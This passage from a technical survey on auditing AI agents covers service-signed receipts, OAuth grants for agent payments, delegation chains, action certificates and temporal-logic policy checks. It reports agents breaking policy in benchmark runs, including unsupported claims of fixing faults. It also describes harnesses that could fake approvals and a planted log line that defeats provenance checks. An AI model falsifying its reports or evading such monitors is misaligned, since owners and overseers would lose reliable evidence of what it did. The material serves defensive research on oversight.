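4. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and fingerprints of what it received and sent back.
5. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with the website's own key.
6. It sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
7. Later, the owner computes the token's fingerprint and asks the log for all receipts labelled with it.
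8. The owner checks each receipt's proof and the website's signature, then decrypts the contents.

The firm would learn of the upload even if the harness had left it out of the agent's log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge such a receipt, because neither has the website's signing key. If someone steals that key, they can sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log added the receipt.

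Many other projects issue "receipts" for agents' actions, but Figuera found that the signature usually comes from the operator's side, for example from the agent platform or a proxy that the operator runs. In his comparison of eight systems, he lists Sello as the only one in which the receiver signs. This seems unfair to Signet, because he also describes the server that an agent calls in Signet as signing its responses with its own key. Signet does lack Sello's public log and separate encryption key for the owner.

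The cryptography takes little time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera's software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt was 467 bytes. He used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include sending anything over a network.

The protocol's most basic limit, which Figuera acknowledges, is that an action produces no receipt unless it reaches a participating service. An agent that deletes local files, or uploads a document to a site that doesn't use Sello, leaves the owner with an empty log, as if it had done nothing. He suggests that selected services could send regular signals during a session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. But he hasn't specified this part, and an operator might be able to block the signals.

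A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. A single receipt can't reveal this, but comparing receipts from several services may, if a real action would have involved all of them. A receipt contains only fingerprints of the data, so the owner needs a copy of the file to find out what the agent uploaded.

Public logs can also return incomplete results. If a log holds twenty receipts for a token and its operator returns only ten, all ten pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the entire log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs. The operator could also sign a statement that the results are complete, which would at least make the operator accountable if they were not. The first version of Sello includes none of these safeguards by default.

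Outsiders gain less from Sello than owners do. A client who distrusts the firm can't read the receipts, because only the firm has the key. Figuera proposes also encrypting receipts to a regulator, who could then read them without the firm's cooperation, but he hasn't built this either.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, since they would do the work and the agent's owner would get the benefit. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. He thinks this could change through regulation, payment systems that settle only when a service issues a receipt, or customers willing to pay more for services that issue them.

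If only some services issue receipts, a missing receipt is weaker evidence than a missing log entry. While adoption is low, a logged call without a receipt most likely means that the service doesn't issue them, though Figuera regards it as a sign that the agent is lying or the service is colluding. A receipt for an action missing from the agent's log is informative even if only one service takes part, because that service must have received a call, or invented one, to sign the receipt.

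## Showing that an action was authorised

A bank's receipt can show that an agent moved money, but not that anyone allowed it to. Companies usually deal with this by having a clerk prepare a payment and a manager approve it, with the approval kept in a record the clerk can't edit. If the amount later looks wrong, an auditor can compare what the manager approved with what the clerk paid. To hide a mismatch, the clerk would need the manager's help or would have to forge an entry in a system that someone else runs.

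Zhao observes that an agent often records the approvals for its own actions, which removes this protection. Suppose a firm's agent prepares a payment of £940 to a supplier, and its harness shows a manager a confirmation box. The harness writes the text in the box, logs the click and makes the payment. A harness that is faulty or built to deceive could log a click that never happened, display £940 and pay £9,400, or ask for confirmation after the money has gone. In each case, the log entry could look identical to one for a proper approval.

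### One payment, from request to log

The remedy is to have a separate system ask the person and keep the answer. OAuth, the standard behind many web pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar, already works this way. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply it to agents. An IETF working group has since adopted their draft and replaced it with the version that Zhao cites. Under OAuth, the payment would go through these steps:

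1. The manager asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent works out which permission it needs.
2. The agent requests that permission from the authorization server, which opens a page in the manager's browser.
3. The manager signs in to the server, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request. The server records the grant.
4. The server sends the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, without ever handling the manager's password.
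5. The agent sends the payment request and the token to the payment service.
6. The payment service checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.

The token is a small file, often signed, that represents the permission. In this example it might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the payment | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | The firm's authorization server | Did that server issue the token, and is it unchanged? |
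| Client | The accounts agent | Is this the agent making the request? |
| Subject | The manager | On whose behalf is the agent acting? |
| Audience | The payment service | Is the token meant for this service? |
| Scope | Make a payment | Does the permission cover this kind of action? |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Is the token still valid? |
| Payment details | The supplier's account, £940 | Do they match the request? |

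The IETF draft allows extra fields, such as the payment details, but doesn't require them. It also describes how an agent can sign each request with a private key. Without such a signature, a thief who copied the token might be able to use it, and the service would still log the requests under the agent's name.

Each party should keep its own record. The authorization server logs who approved what and when, the agent logs its request with the grant's number, and the payment service logs the payee, the amount and its decision. The IETF draft advises services to log a token's identifier or fingerprint rather than the token itself, since anyone who finds a working token in a log could use it. A reviewer can use the identifier to match the records.

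A payment service can check a signed token on its own, but it has to query the authorization server to check an opaque one. The server can log each query, so opaque tokens can give the reviewer another record of when the permission was used.

A valid token doesn't prove that a person approved anything, because OAuth lets an agent obtain one using only its own credentials. Zhao's policy P-7 excludes tokens obtained this way, so a reviewer checking the March claim has to find out how the agent obtained each token.

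### Turning a click into a grant

Many agents ask for confirmation partway through a task, after the original permission was issued. Clicking to confirm isn't authorization by itself, so the IETF draft requires a grant from the authorization server to back it.

The draft suggests the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which contacts the manager separately, for instance through an app on her phone. She approves or refuses there, and the server informs the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper on login and permission systems for agents, recommends CIBA for tasks that take hours or days, because the agent can do other work while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues' draft notes that CIBA doesn't suit mid-task confirmations well and that these may need further design work.

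CIBA also lets the agent attach a message explaining the request. The white paper presents this as a way to help people decide, but it means the agent may write the text the manager relies on. She could read "pay the March invoice, £940" and approve a request that permits any payment. It would be safer for the server to display the details it will put in the token, and to keep a copy of what it displayed.

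A logged click still has some value as evidence. The click for tx-23, the email to the press address, suggests that someone at the firm took part. Zhao leaves open when such a click should carry legal or organisational weight. A grant can't stop an action unless some component checks it first. The gateway in Zhao's case delivered tx-23 without looking for a grant, and he recommends that it look for one before delivering.

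### Why the record has to include the amount

A grant that covers "a payment" is too vague to support a claim that the manager approved this payment. If the agent pays the supplier £9,400, the grant covers that payment whether the manager saw and approved £9,400 on her screen or £940.

If the authorization server records only that she approved a payment, its log is the same in both histories. So is the payment service's log, because £9,400 went out each time. The agent's log can also be the same, because the agent's own side writes it. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so no sound decision rule can return it on these records, by the two-worlds proof above.

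Zhao proves this for any policy that requires a person to approve the details that determine an action's effect. If the independent records lack the approval of even one action, or leave out one of the required details, the claim can't be supported. His assumption that the audited party never invents an action doesn't extend to approvals, so it doesn't help. Once the authorization server records the approved amount, its log differs between the two histories, so the reviewer can tell them apart.

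The details that matter depend on the action. For a payment, they include the payee's account, the amount and the currency. For an email, they include the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint and, if the policy covers it, the text. For a changed file, they include its location and the fingerprint of the new content. Recording the content itself or its fingerprint is better than recording a link to a shared document or the name of a mailing list, which can stay the same while the document or the membership changes. However, correcting even one typing error after approval changes the fingerprint and requires a new grant.

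The IETF draft also describes transaction tokens. A payment service often consists of several smaller programs, and passing the original token among them increases the risk of theft. The service can instead exchange it for a short-lived token that is valid for one transaction and states the amount. An attacker who steals the new token can't use it for a larger payment. However, the amount may come from the agent's request, so if the manager's grant didn't specify an amount, the transaction token doesn't show that she approved one.

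### Acting for someone else

The examples so far assume that the payment service knows it is dealing with an agent and whom the agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "authenticated delegation" for an arrangement in which a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has the permissions it needs. The paper proposes a signed credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user.

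One of their examples shows why the agent's properties matter. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a physician and gives it a patient's full record, including a video the agent can't process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which everyone overlooks. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

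*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, argues that applying OAuth to agents without changes leads to one of two bad practices: either the agent reuses the person's own token, or the firm gives it a static key with broad access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that services often log an agent's calls the same way as the user's own.

Evidence of who acted is weaker when an agent uses a person's credentials or several agents share a key. If an agent uses a manager's token, the payment service's log shows the manager's name whether she or the agent made the payment. If five agents share a key, the log shows which key was used but not which agent used it. Even if the records are complete and unaltered, a reviewer can't tell from them who acted. Passwords shared between employees cause the same problem, but an agent can take hundreds of actions under someone's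 name while that person is also working.

Giving each agent its own identifier is not enough to show who is responsible for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a registration method for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Any program could use this method to register itself and receive an identifier. The identifier was not linked to a developer or company, so a reviewer could use it to tell two agents apart but not to find out who was responsible for either.

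Older services may accept only a simple key. The white paper suggests that a gateway accept the agent's detailed token and exchange it for the key. The older service then logs the key, so the gateway's log is the only record that connects the action to the agent and the person.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the accounts agent asks a second agent, run by another company, to convert £940 into euros and pay the supplier. The bank now needs to know whether the second agent's authority really goes back to the manager. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, requires the service to validate the entire chain. Each party that delegates must consent explicitly, and no one may pass on more than they have. If $P_0$ is the set of actions that the manager may authorise, $P_1$ the set that she permits the accounts agent,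 and $P_2$ the set that the accounts agent passes on, then

$$P_2 \subseteq P_1 \subseteq P_0$$

For example, the manager may be able to approve payments of up to £5,000 but permit the accounts agent to make only this one. The second agent then can't get permission for a larger payment, even one the manager could have approved. The proposal also recommends time limits and requires a way to revoke permissions.

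The chain is reliable evidence only if its records are reliable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. In the example, if nobody can verify what the accounts agent passed on, the second agent can still prove that it received an instruction, but not that the instruction matched the manager's grant. The manager's approval remains good evidence of what she permitted.

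Much of this chain still has no standard form of evidence. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable delegation chain. It reports that industry guidelines and a NIST project on software and AI identity both treat the missing format as an obstacle to adoption by companies. MCP's specification covers the connection between an agent and a tool's server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* noted in October 2025 that when that server calls another service, developers often write their own method of proving the server's authority. If two companies run separate authorization servers, a reviewer may also need logs from both.

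The start of the chain is also unsettled. The IETF draft does not cover how an agent translates a task in ordinary language into a request for permission. If the manager writes "pay what we owe the supplier", the grant may show that she approved £940, but not how the agent arrived at that figure. South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into access rules that people can audit. Keeping the original instruction with the resulting rule would at least let a reviewer compare them.

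Even a complete chain would show only who passed which permission to whom. If the second agent chose a poor exchange rate, the records might show which agent acted, but the manager, either company or the developer could be at fault. Zhao leaves the question of who is responsible when agents delegate to one another in a chain to future work.

### A certificate for each action

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* proposes keeping an action's permission, approval and outcome in one certificate. Its author, Zexun Wang of Ond Holdings, adapted the idea from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check. Despite the name, the certificate's "proof" is a bundle of records and fingerprints, not a mathematical proof that the action was allowed.

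The certificate has five parts.

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Action envelope | The agent and its goal; the systems and actions permitted; who requested the action and who had final authority; where its effects go |
| Runtime receipts | What the software running the agent, or a separate control, reported before and after the tool call |
| Approval receipts | Who decided, what they decided, when, and through which system |
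| Proof state | A summary, the evidence, and the results of checks |
| Integrity references | Fingerprints and, where available, attestations |

The software starts the certificate before the agent acts. It first decides whether to allow the action, simulate it, hold it for approval or block it. It then opens a record, saves the agent's assumptions, waits for a person's approval if necessary, and adds the outcome.

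The certificate states how far an approval could control the action. In the strongest class, the software could pause the action before it had any effect. In another, a separate control enforced the decision. The two weaker classes cover actions that ran without a firm stop and records that the software imported afterwards. These distinctions are useful because a reviewer who sees only "approved" might give all four classes the same weight, although an approval imported after a payment couldn't have prevented it.

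OSuite, the software in which Wang implemented the scheme, issues and checks the certificates. It recalculates the envelope, the risk result, the policy and the fingerprints, then reports missing evidence or differences from the saved version. A customer can also export the bundle and verify its fingerprint. These checks can reveal later changes, but they offer little to a client who distrusts the operator if the operator runs OSuite. Wang leaves stronger verification by outside parties to future work.

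To evaluate the scheme, Wang wrote 24 test actions and replayed them in four types of agent software, which produced 96 traces. The correct decision was to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, require approval in 28 and block it in 24. The counts below come from the rates he reports.

| Version | Correct decisions, of 96 | Sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 56 | Not reported |
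| A single risk score | 36 | Not reported |
| Full scheme | 96 | 28 |
| Without facts about the destination and accounts | 84 | 16 |
| Without information on how far approval could control the action | 88 | 36 |
| Without integrity references | 96 | 28 |

The perfect score is weak evidence because Wang designed both the scheme and the benchmark. He also withheld the scenarios and the exact decision thresholds, so outsiders can't repeat the test. He cautions that the score shows only that the scheme's decisions match the categories the benchmark was built to test.

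The versions with parts removed are more informative. Without facts about the destination and accounts, the software made twelve errors and sent twelve fewer actions for approval. The errors were probably those same twelve actions, which would mean the software could no longer recognise some actions that needed a person's approval. This fits the argument for including an action's details in its authorisation. On average, only about half of the expected runtime receipts were present, partly because one of the four types of software could import records only after the event.

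The experiment tested whether the software made the expected decision before an action, but not whether an auditor could later use a certificate to establish that a person had approved the action.

### One approval or sixty

If the firm has sixty invoices to pay, the manager could approve each payment separately, just before the agent makes it. A mistake would then affect only one payment. But separate approvals may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's proposals. This bias led Zhao to allow batches. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* raises a similar concern about consent fatigue when users have to approve every tool individually, and suggests governing access through broader policies.

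One form of broader permission is a closed list. The manager could approve sixty entries, each giving a payee, an amount and an invoice fingerprint. A reviewer could then check every payment against the list, so the evidence would be as strong as that from sixty separate grants. Each entry should permit only one payment, because otherwise the agent could pay the same invoice twice and still stay within the grant.

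Alternatively, she could let the agent pay any known supplier up to £1,000 per payment. The records could then support a claim that every payment fell within a limit she had approved, but not that she had approved each payment. Without a limit on the total, sixty payments could cost the firm £60,000.

A closed list seems the best choice for routine payments, with separate approval for new payees and unusually large amounts. The main argument for it is that a reviewer can easily check the result. Zhao offers no measurements showing that people read a list more carefully than single requests, and a false invoice may be easier to miss among sixty entries than on its own.

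Neither form of approval shows what the manager understood. A grant can establish that someone signed in to her account and approved a £940 payment to a particular supplier, but not that she read the invoice or knew that the agent had taken the account number from a suspicious email. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

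Timing can count against an approval. If the authorization server logs both when it displayed the list and when the manager approved it, a gap of two seconds is strong evidence that she didn't read sixty entries. A gap of ten minutes is much weaker evidence that she did read them, because she may have spent the time on the phone.

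## Checking a whole run against policy

A grant covers one action, but most policies also have rules about what must happen before and after it. For example, a telephone company may require its agent to check a customer's contract before restoring a line and to test the connection after a repair. A reviewer must examine the whole run to check such rules, whereas agent benchmarks usually score how the run ended.

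### A run that ended well and broke a rule

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a run in which this difference matters. The agent in the run works for a phone company in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers under a written policy.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | The agent looks up line L1002. The record shows that the line is suspended and that its contract ended on 31 January 2025. |
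| 14–27 | The customer pays an overdue bill. |
| 28 | The agent restores the line. |
| 37 | The agent transfers the customer to a human colleague. |

The policy forbids restoring a line after such a record, yet the benchmark gave the run a full score of 1.0. Its outcome check required only the transfer to a human, which took place. Huang points out that this check can require an action but can't forbid one.

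Outcome checks can do better than this. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives agents office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and 232 of its 824 criteria test for forbidden results. In one task, the agent must add three interviews to a calendar that already contains 283 events, and it fails unless the final calendar has exactly 286. A similar test for restored lines would have caught the run above. But the final state often doesn't show the order of events. If a database contains a payment and an approval without reliable times, an outcome check can't establish which came first.

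Successful runs often seem to break rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. The exact shares are uncertain because the violations were judged by a language model, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, such as task definitions that left out legitimate ways to solve a task.

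*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that agents break rules even when they could complete the task without doing so. Eight models each attempted 648 tasks four times. For 86% of the tasks with usable results, at least one attempt succeeded without a violation, and the models completed only 35 tasks exclusively by breaking a rule. On average, however, only about a third of the attempts at a task were both successful and compliant, so the models didn't reliably complete tasks within the rules.

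*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) notes that some tools in these benchmarks carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures it observed on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the database ended up in the wrong state but no tool reported an error, so an operator who monitored only error messages would have missed them.

### Rules about a sequence of events

Under the contract rule, the agent must never restore a line once a record shows that the line's contract has ended. Computer scientists write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

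| Operator | Meaning at a given point in the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}$ | Always, from this point on | The agent never restores the line |
| $\mathbf{F}$ | Eventually: now or at some later point | The agent runs a diagnostic |
| $\mathbf{O}$ | Once: now or at some earlier point | A person approved the deletion |

Let $e(\ell)$ mean that a returned record shows an ended contract for line $\ell$, and let $\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))$ mean that the agent restores that line. Huang writes the rule as

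$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\big(e(\ell) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))\big)$$

Once a record shows that a line's contract has ended, the agent must not restore that line at any point in the rest of the run. In the example, $e(\text{L1002})$ is true at step 10, so restoring L1002 at step 28 breaks the rule. A short program can check the finished log for violations without using a language model. The program should also report how many runs the rule applied to, because a run in which no record shows an ended contract satisfies the rule trivially.

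*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every check on its individual steps and still violate the policy. Suppose a firm requires a manager's approval before an agent pays one supplier more than £1,000 in a day. Three payments of £400 would each pass a check on the amount, but a rule applied to the whole run can add them up and detect that the £1,200 total requires approval.

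Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, combine many such rules into a compliance score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

A weighted compliance score is useful for training agents because it gives credit for partial compliance. For an audit, reporting each rule separately is better, because a run can score 0.95 and still break the one rule the client cares about. The score also depends on weights that the engineers chose.

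Even an exact rule gives poor results if the log lacks the events it refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks. One of them requires an earlier approval for any destructive action:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a\,\big(\mathrm{destructive}(a) \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathrm{approved}(a)\big)$$

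The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70%) in runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%), including 79% of those in banking, because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals and the program treated every risky action as unapproved. Under Zhao's decision rule, these flags would not establish violations, because a missing approval counts against the agent only if the record of approvals is complete.

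An attacker may also be able to write into the log that a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where information such as a payee's account came from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of these rules in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the researchers tied the information to the lookup that had produced it.

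### Whether the reasons for an action still stand

In another τ²-bench run, the agent broke none of Huang's rules, but its decision made no sense. A customer's mobile data wasn't working. The agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and told them they hadn't exceeded their limit. It then tried several other fixes without success, read the same figure again, and told the customer they still had plenty of data. At the next step, it sold them another gigabyte for $2.00.

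The sale followed the rules for data top-ups. The amount was below the 2 GB maximum, and the agent had already obtained the price and checked the customer's usage. The outcome check gave the run a score of zero, but that score doesn't show that the agent made a needless sale.

Huang's framework therefore includes a second test, which checks whether the facts an action depends on still stand in the agent's recorded context. The method comes from *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which developed it for long conversations. A program records the observations and conclusions in the conversation and links each one to whatever it depends on and whatever contradicts it. In Huang's version, when someone corrects or withdraws an entry, that entry and everything that depends on it no longer stand. The program keeps the old entries so that a reviewer can see why a conclusion lost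 its support.

Let $\mathrm{arg}(a)$ be the entry for the claim that the agent should take action $a$. Let $\mathrm{Dep}^*(\mathrm{arg}(a))$ contain that entry and everything it directly or indirectly rests on, and let $\mathrm{St}$ be the set of entries that still stand. The action is grounded if

$$\mathrm{Dep}^*(\mathrm{arg}(a)) \subseteq \mathrm{St}$$

An action without any such entry is not grounded. In the example, the only justification for a top-up is that the customer's data has run out. Both readings contradict this, so the sale fails the test. An agent would also fail if it relied on a fact that someone had already corrected.

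An action can pass this test and still violate the policy. In another run, the agent restored a line with an expired contract. Every supporting check was in place, so the action was grounded, but the policy forbade it. An ungrounded action can also be right if the agent guesses correctly.

The difficult part is building the map, for which He and colleagues use a language model to sort each message into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising. The check is then quick and needs no further model call, but its result is exact only for the map, which may not match the run. If the language model misses a correction, an action that relies on the old fact will pass. The map also describes only the recorded text, and Huang makes no claim about the agent's internal beliefs.

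In a finance task by Panavas and colleagues, the handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found a $7,500 item that a junior analyst had approved for himself. It looked up the analyst's profile, but then misidentified him in its reasoning as the Finance Controller and cleared the item. A support test could flag this decision if the map kept the profile as the standing fact, but it would miss the error if the map treated the model's later statement as a correction.

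### What three observers can know

Whether it is possible to tell if a run follows a rule depends on the information available at the time. Huang compares the information available to a reviewer who has the finished log, to the agent when it makes a decision, and to a gate, which is a program that examines each tool call before the harness executes it.

| Observer | Information available | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
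|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The complete log, and sometimes task records that the agent never saw | Any rule about recorded events, including events that must happen later | Rules about facts that nobody recorded |
| Agent | The text so far and the action it is considering | Whether the action rests on facts that still stand, or an earlier event forbids it | Rules that depend on later events |
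| Gate | The text so far and the proposed tool call | Whether a prohibition or an unmet precondition applies to the call | Whether the agent will later do something it must do |

These limits rest on the same idea as the two-worlds proof above.

The contract rule, as written above, refers to the rest of the run, which a gate can't know. On a finished run, it is equivalent to a rule that looks backwards:

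$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\big(\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell)) \Rightarrow \neg \mathbf{O}\,e(\ell)\big)$$

The agent may not restore a line if any earlier record showed that the line's contract had ended. A gate can apply this version at step 28 if it still has the record from step 10, and can block the restoration before it happens.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into such gates. The rules block a call either while a condition holds or until one does. For example, the software turned the airline policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks changes to those reservations. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a condition by asserting it. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before it retries a failed call.

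A gate can forbid an action but can't make one happen. Suppose the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathrm{repair} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathrm{diagnostic}\big)$$

The gate has no reason to block the repair request, because the agent may still run the diagnostic later. If the agent then stops without running it, there is no further call to block, and only the finished log can show that the diagnostic never took place.

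*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a more general version of this limit. A gate can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules for which any violation becomes definite at some point in the run. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not such a rule, because a confirmation could always come later. Software that could hold back the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce it. But a gate has to decide before the payment goes out and can't recall the money afterwards, and blocking the payment would stop some runs that would have complied.

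Engineers can sometimes replace a duty with a precondition. For instance, a gate could block the agent from closing a repair ticket until it has run the diagnostic. This seems sensible, but an agent that never closes the ticket can still skip the diagnostic, so a reviewer would also have to look for unfinished work.

Some checks have to wait until the agent is acting. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that has to visit several rooms. A program can check the robot's plan against policy in advance, but checking whether a room is closed for a medical procedure requires information about the situation at the time, and checking whether the robot moves safely requires measurements during the movement.

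Even a well-designed gate works only if every relevant call passes through it and nothing changes between the check and the action. A gate also affects what the agent does next. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models with a gate that blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the identical call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the models. A stricter gate, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, produced the worst results of any setting for four of the seven, because the agents had no chance to recover. Logs from runs without a gate are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave with one.

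### Adding the methods together

Huang tested how the methods combine on 456 released τ²-bench telecom runs, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The rule checker used twenty human-audited rules from the benchmark's policy and troubleshooting guide. One rule forbids text and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke it in 452 runs, and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found the same behavior in 128 of 140 Claude runs. Huang left this rule out of the totals because it concerns only formatting and would flag almost every run.

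| Method added | What it looks for | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | A run that didn't end as the task required | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A violation of any of the other nineteen rules | 338 | 391 |
| Support test | A closing claim or top-up without support | 117 | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Early signs that the run will fail | 183 | 407 |
| Gate for the contract rule | A forbidden restoration | 30, in a replay | 407 |

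The contract rule gives the clearest result. The agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. In each of those 30 runs, the record showing that the contract had ended was already in the agent's context. The outcome check scored 22 of the 30 as successes.

Many of the other violations are harder to interpret. The rule checker found 540 cases in which a run broke one of the nineteen rules. In 307 of these, the checker applied one of four rules using information about the fault from task records that the agent never saw, so the agent may not have known that the rule applied.

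The support test mostly found unsupported closing claims. Agents claimed to have fixed the fault 181 times, and 123 of those times they had no healthy diagnostic result from after their last change. An unsupported claim can still be true, and 71 of the 117 flagged runs passed the outcome check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes "false success", in which the agent claims a success that did not happen, from "corrupt success", in which the task succeeds but the agent breaks the procedure.

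The warning monitor estimates from the first part of a run whether something will go wrong. Huang trained it on the outcome check's verdicts, and it detected 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 violations of the contract rule. When trained on those violations instead, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that hadn't broken the rule. In a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the outcome-trained monitor also missed all 22 contract violations.

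A monitor learns to predict whatever its training labels record, so one trained on outcomes can't confirm that an agent followed the rules. Its agreement with the outcome check isn't independent evidence either. The two had 161 flagged runs in common, compared with about 93 expected if they had flagged runs independently.

Warnings can still be useful when engineers define the hazard directly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of an agent reaching an unsafe state specified by experts, such as a stove left on while a household robot is away. When the monitor prompted household agents to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the agents completed about 80% as many tasks as before.

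The gate in Huang's experiment blocked all 30 forbidden restorations. This test added no runs to the total, but it supports the stronger claim that the agent can't carry out a restoration that breaks the rule, provided that every restoration passes through the gate and the gate retains the contract records. This claim applies only to the deployment with the gate, which Huang's assurance ledger lists separately from the original deployment. Huang only replayed the recorded calls, so the test doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

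No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. The agent may still have violated the policy in some of them, because each method can detect only particular failures, and the twenty rules are one interpretation of the policy.

The figures also don't measure how often today's agents break rules. The agent in the 456 runs was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The instruments were simplified versions of the published methods. Two fixed rules replaced the language model that would build the support map, and the monitor was a basic statistical classifier. A second rule checker gave the same verdict as the first every time, but it relied on the same interpretation of the policy. The experiment tests whether Huang's accounting can combine different kinds of evidence without treating them as interchangeable.

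Panavas and colleagues provide better evidence for newer models. They tested thirty model configurations in July 2026, and the best, a version of Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. The failed trials didn't necessarily involve a violation, because a trial also fails if the agent leaves required work undone. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the scores of the leading models, but Panavas and colleagues report that the missed criterion was frequently a control, such as an approval or a requirement to put a case on hold.

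### What rules over events miss

The contract rule covers only what the agent's records show, and the records can be wrong. If the database is out of date, an agent can follow this rule and still restore a line whose contract has actually ended. The agent, the gate and the reviewer would have no way to detect this from the log.

Sometimes the relevant fact exists but the agent never receives it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a benchmark of such cases, in which tools return ordinary business data without policy information. For example, an agent might send a file to a contractor whose access ended yesterday, when neither the file nor the request includes that fact. Their enforcement software, which had the missing facts, did substantially better than a filter that examined only content. This helps if the firm keeps those facts up to date, but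 the accuracy of the check then depends on another database.

Vague policies are harder for a program to check. A program can check whether an email contains a name from a client list, but "disclose no identifying information" also covers a combination of details that would let a reader work out who the client is. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, passes such conditions to a language model. Ray shows that a fallible judge misses some violations and blocks some harmless actions, and that beyond some limit, a judge with the same information can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. An operator who relies on such a judge can state an error rate for the rule but can't guarantee compliance.

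Translating a policy into an exact rule can also lose its purpose. One of Huang's rules is "check usage before refuelling", and the agent satisfied it in all 181 runs where it applied. These include the run in which the agent checked the customer's usage twice, found plenty of data left, and sold them more. The people who wrote the policy presumably wanted the agent to act on the result. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a translation is correct if the original text and the formal rule lead to the same decision in every situation, but nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. A verdict on policy compliance should therefore include both the original sentence and the formal rule, so readers can judge whether they match.

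Some requirements concern several runs at once. A firm may promise that its agent treats customers alike if they differ only in irrelevant details, such as their names. A reviewer can't check this from the log of a single run, however complete, because it requires comparing how the agent handled two similar customers. Huang's logic describes one run at a time and would need an extension to express such a promise.

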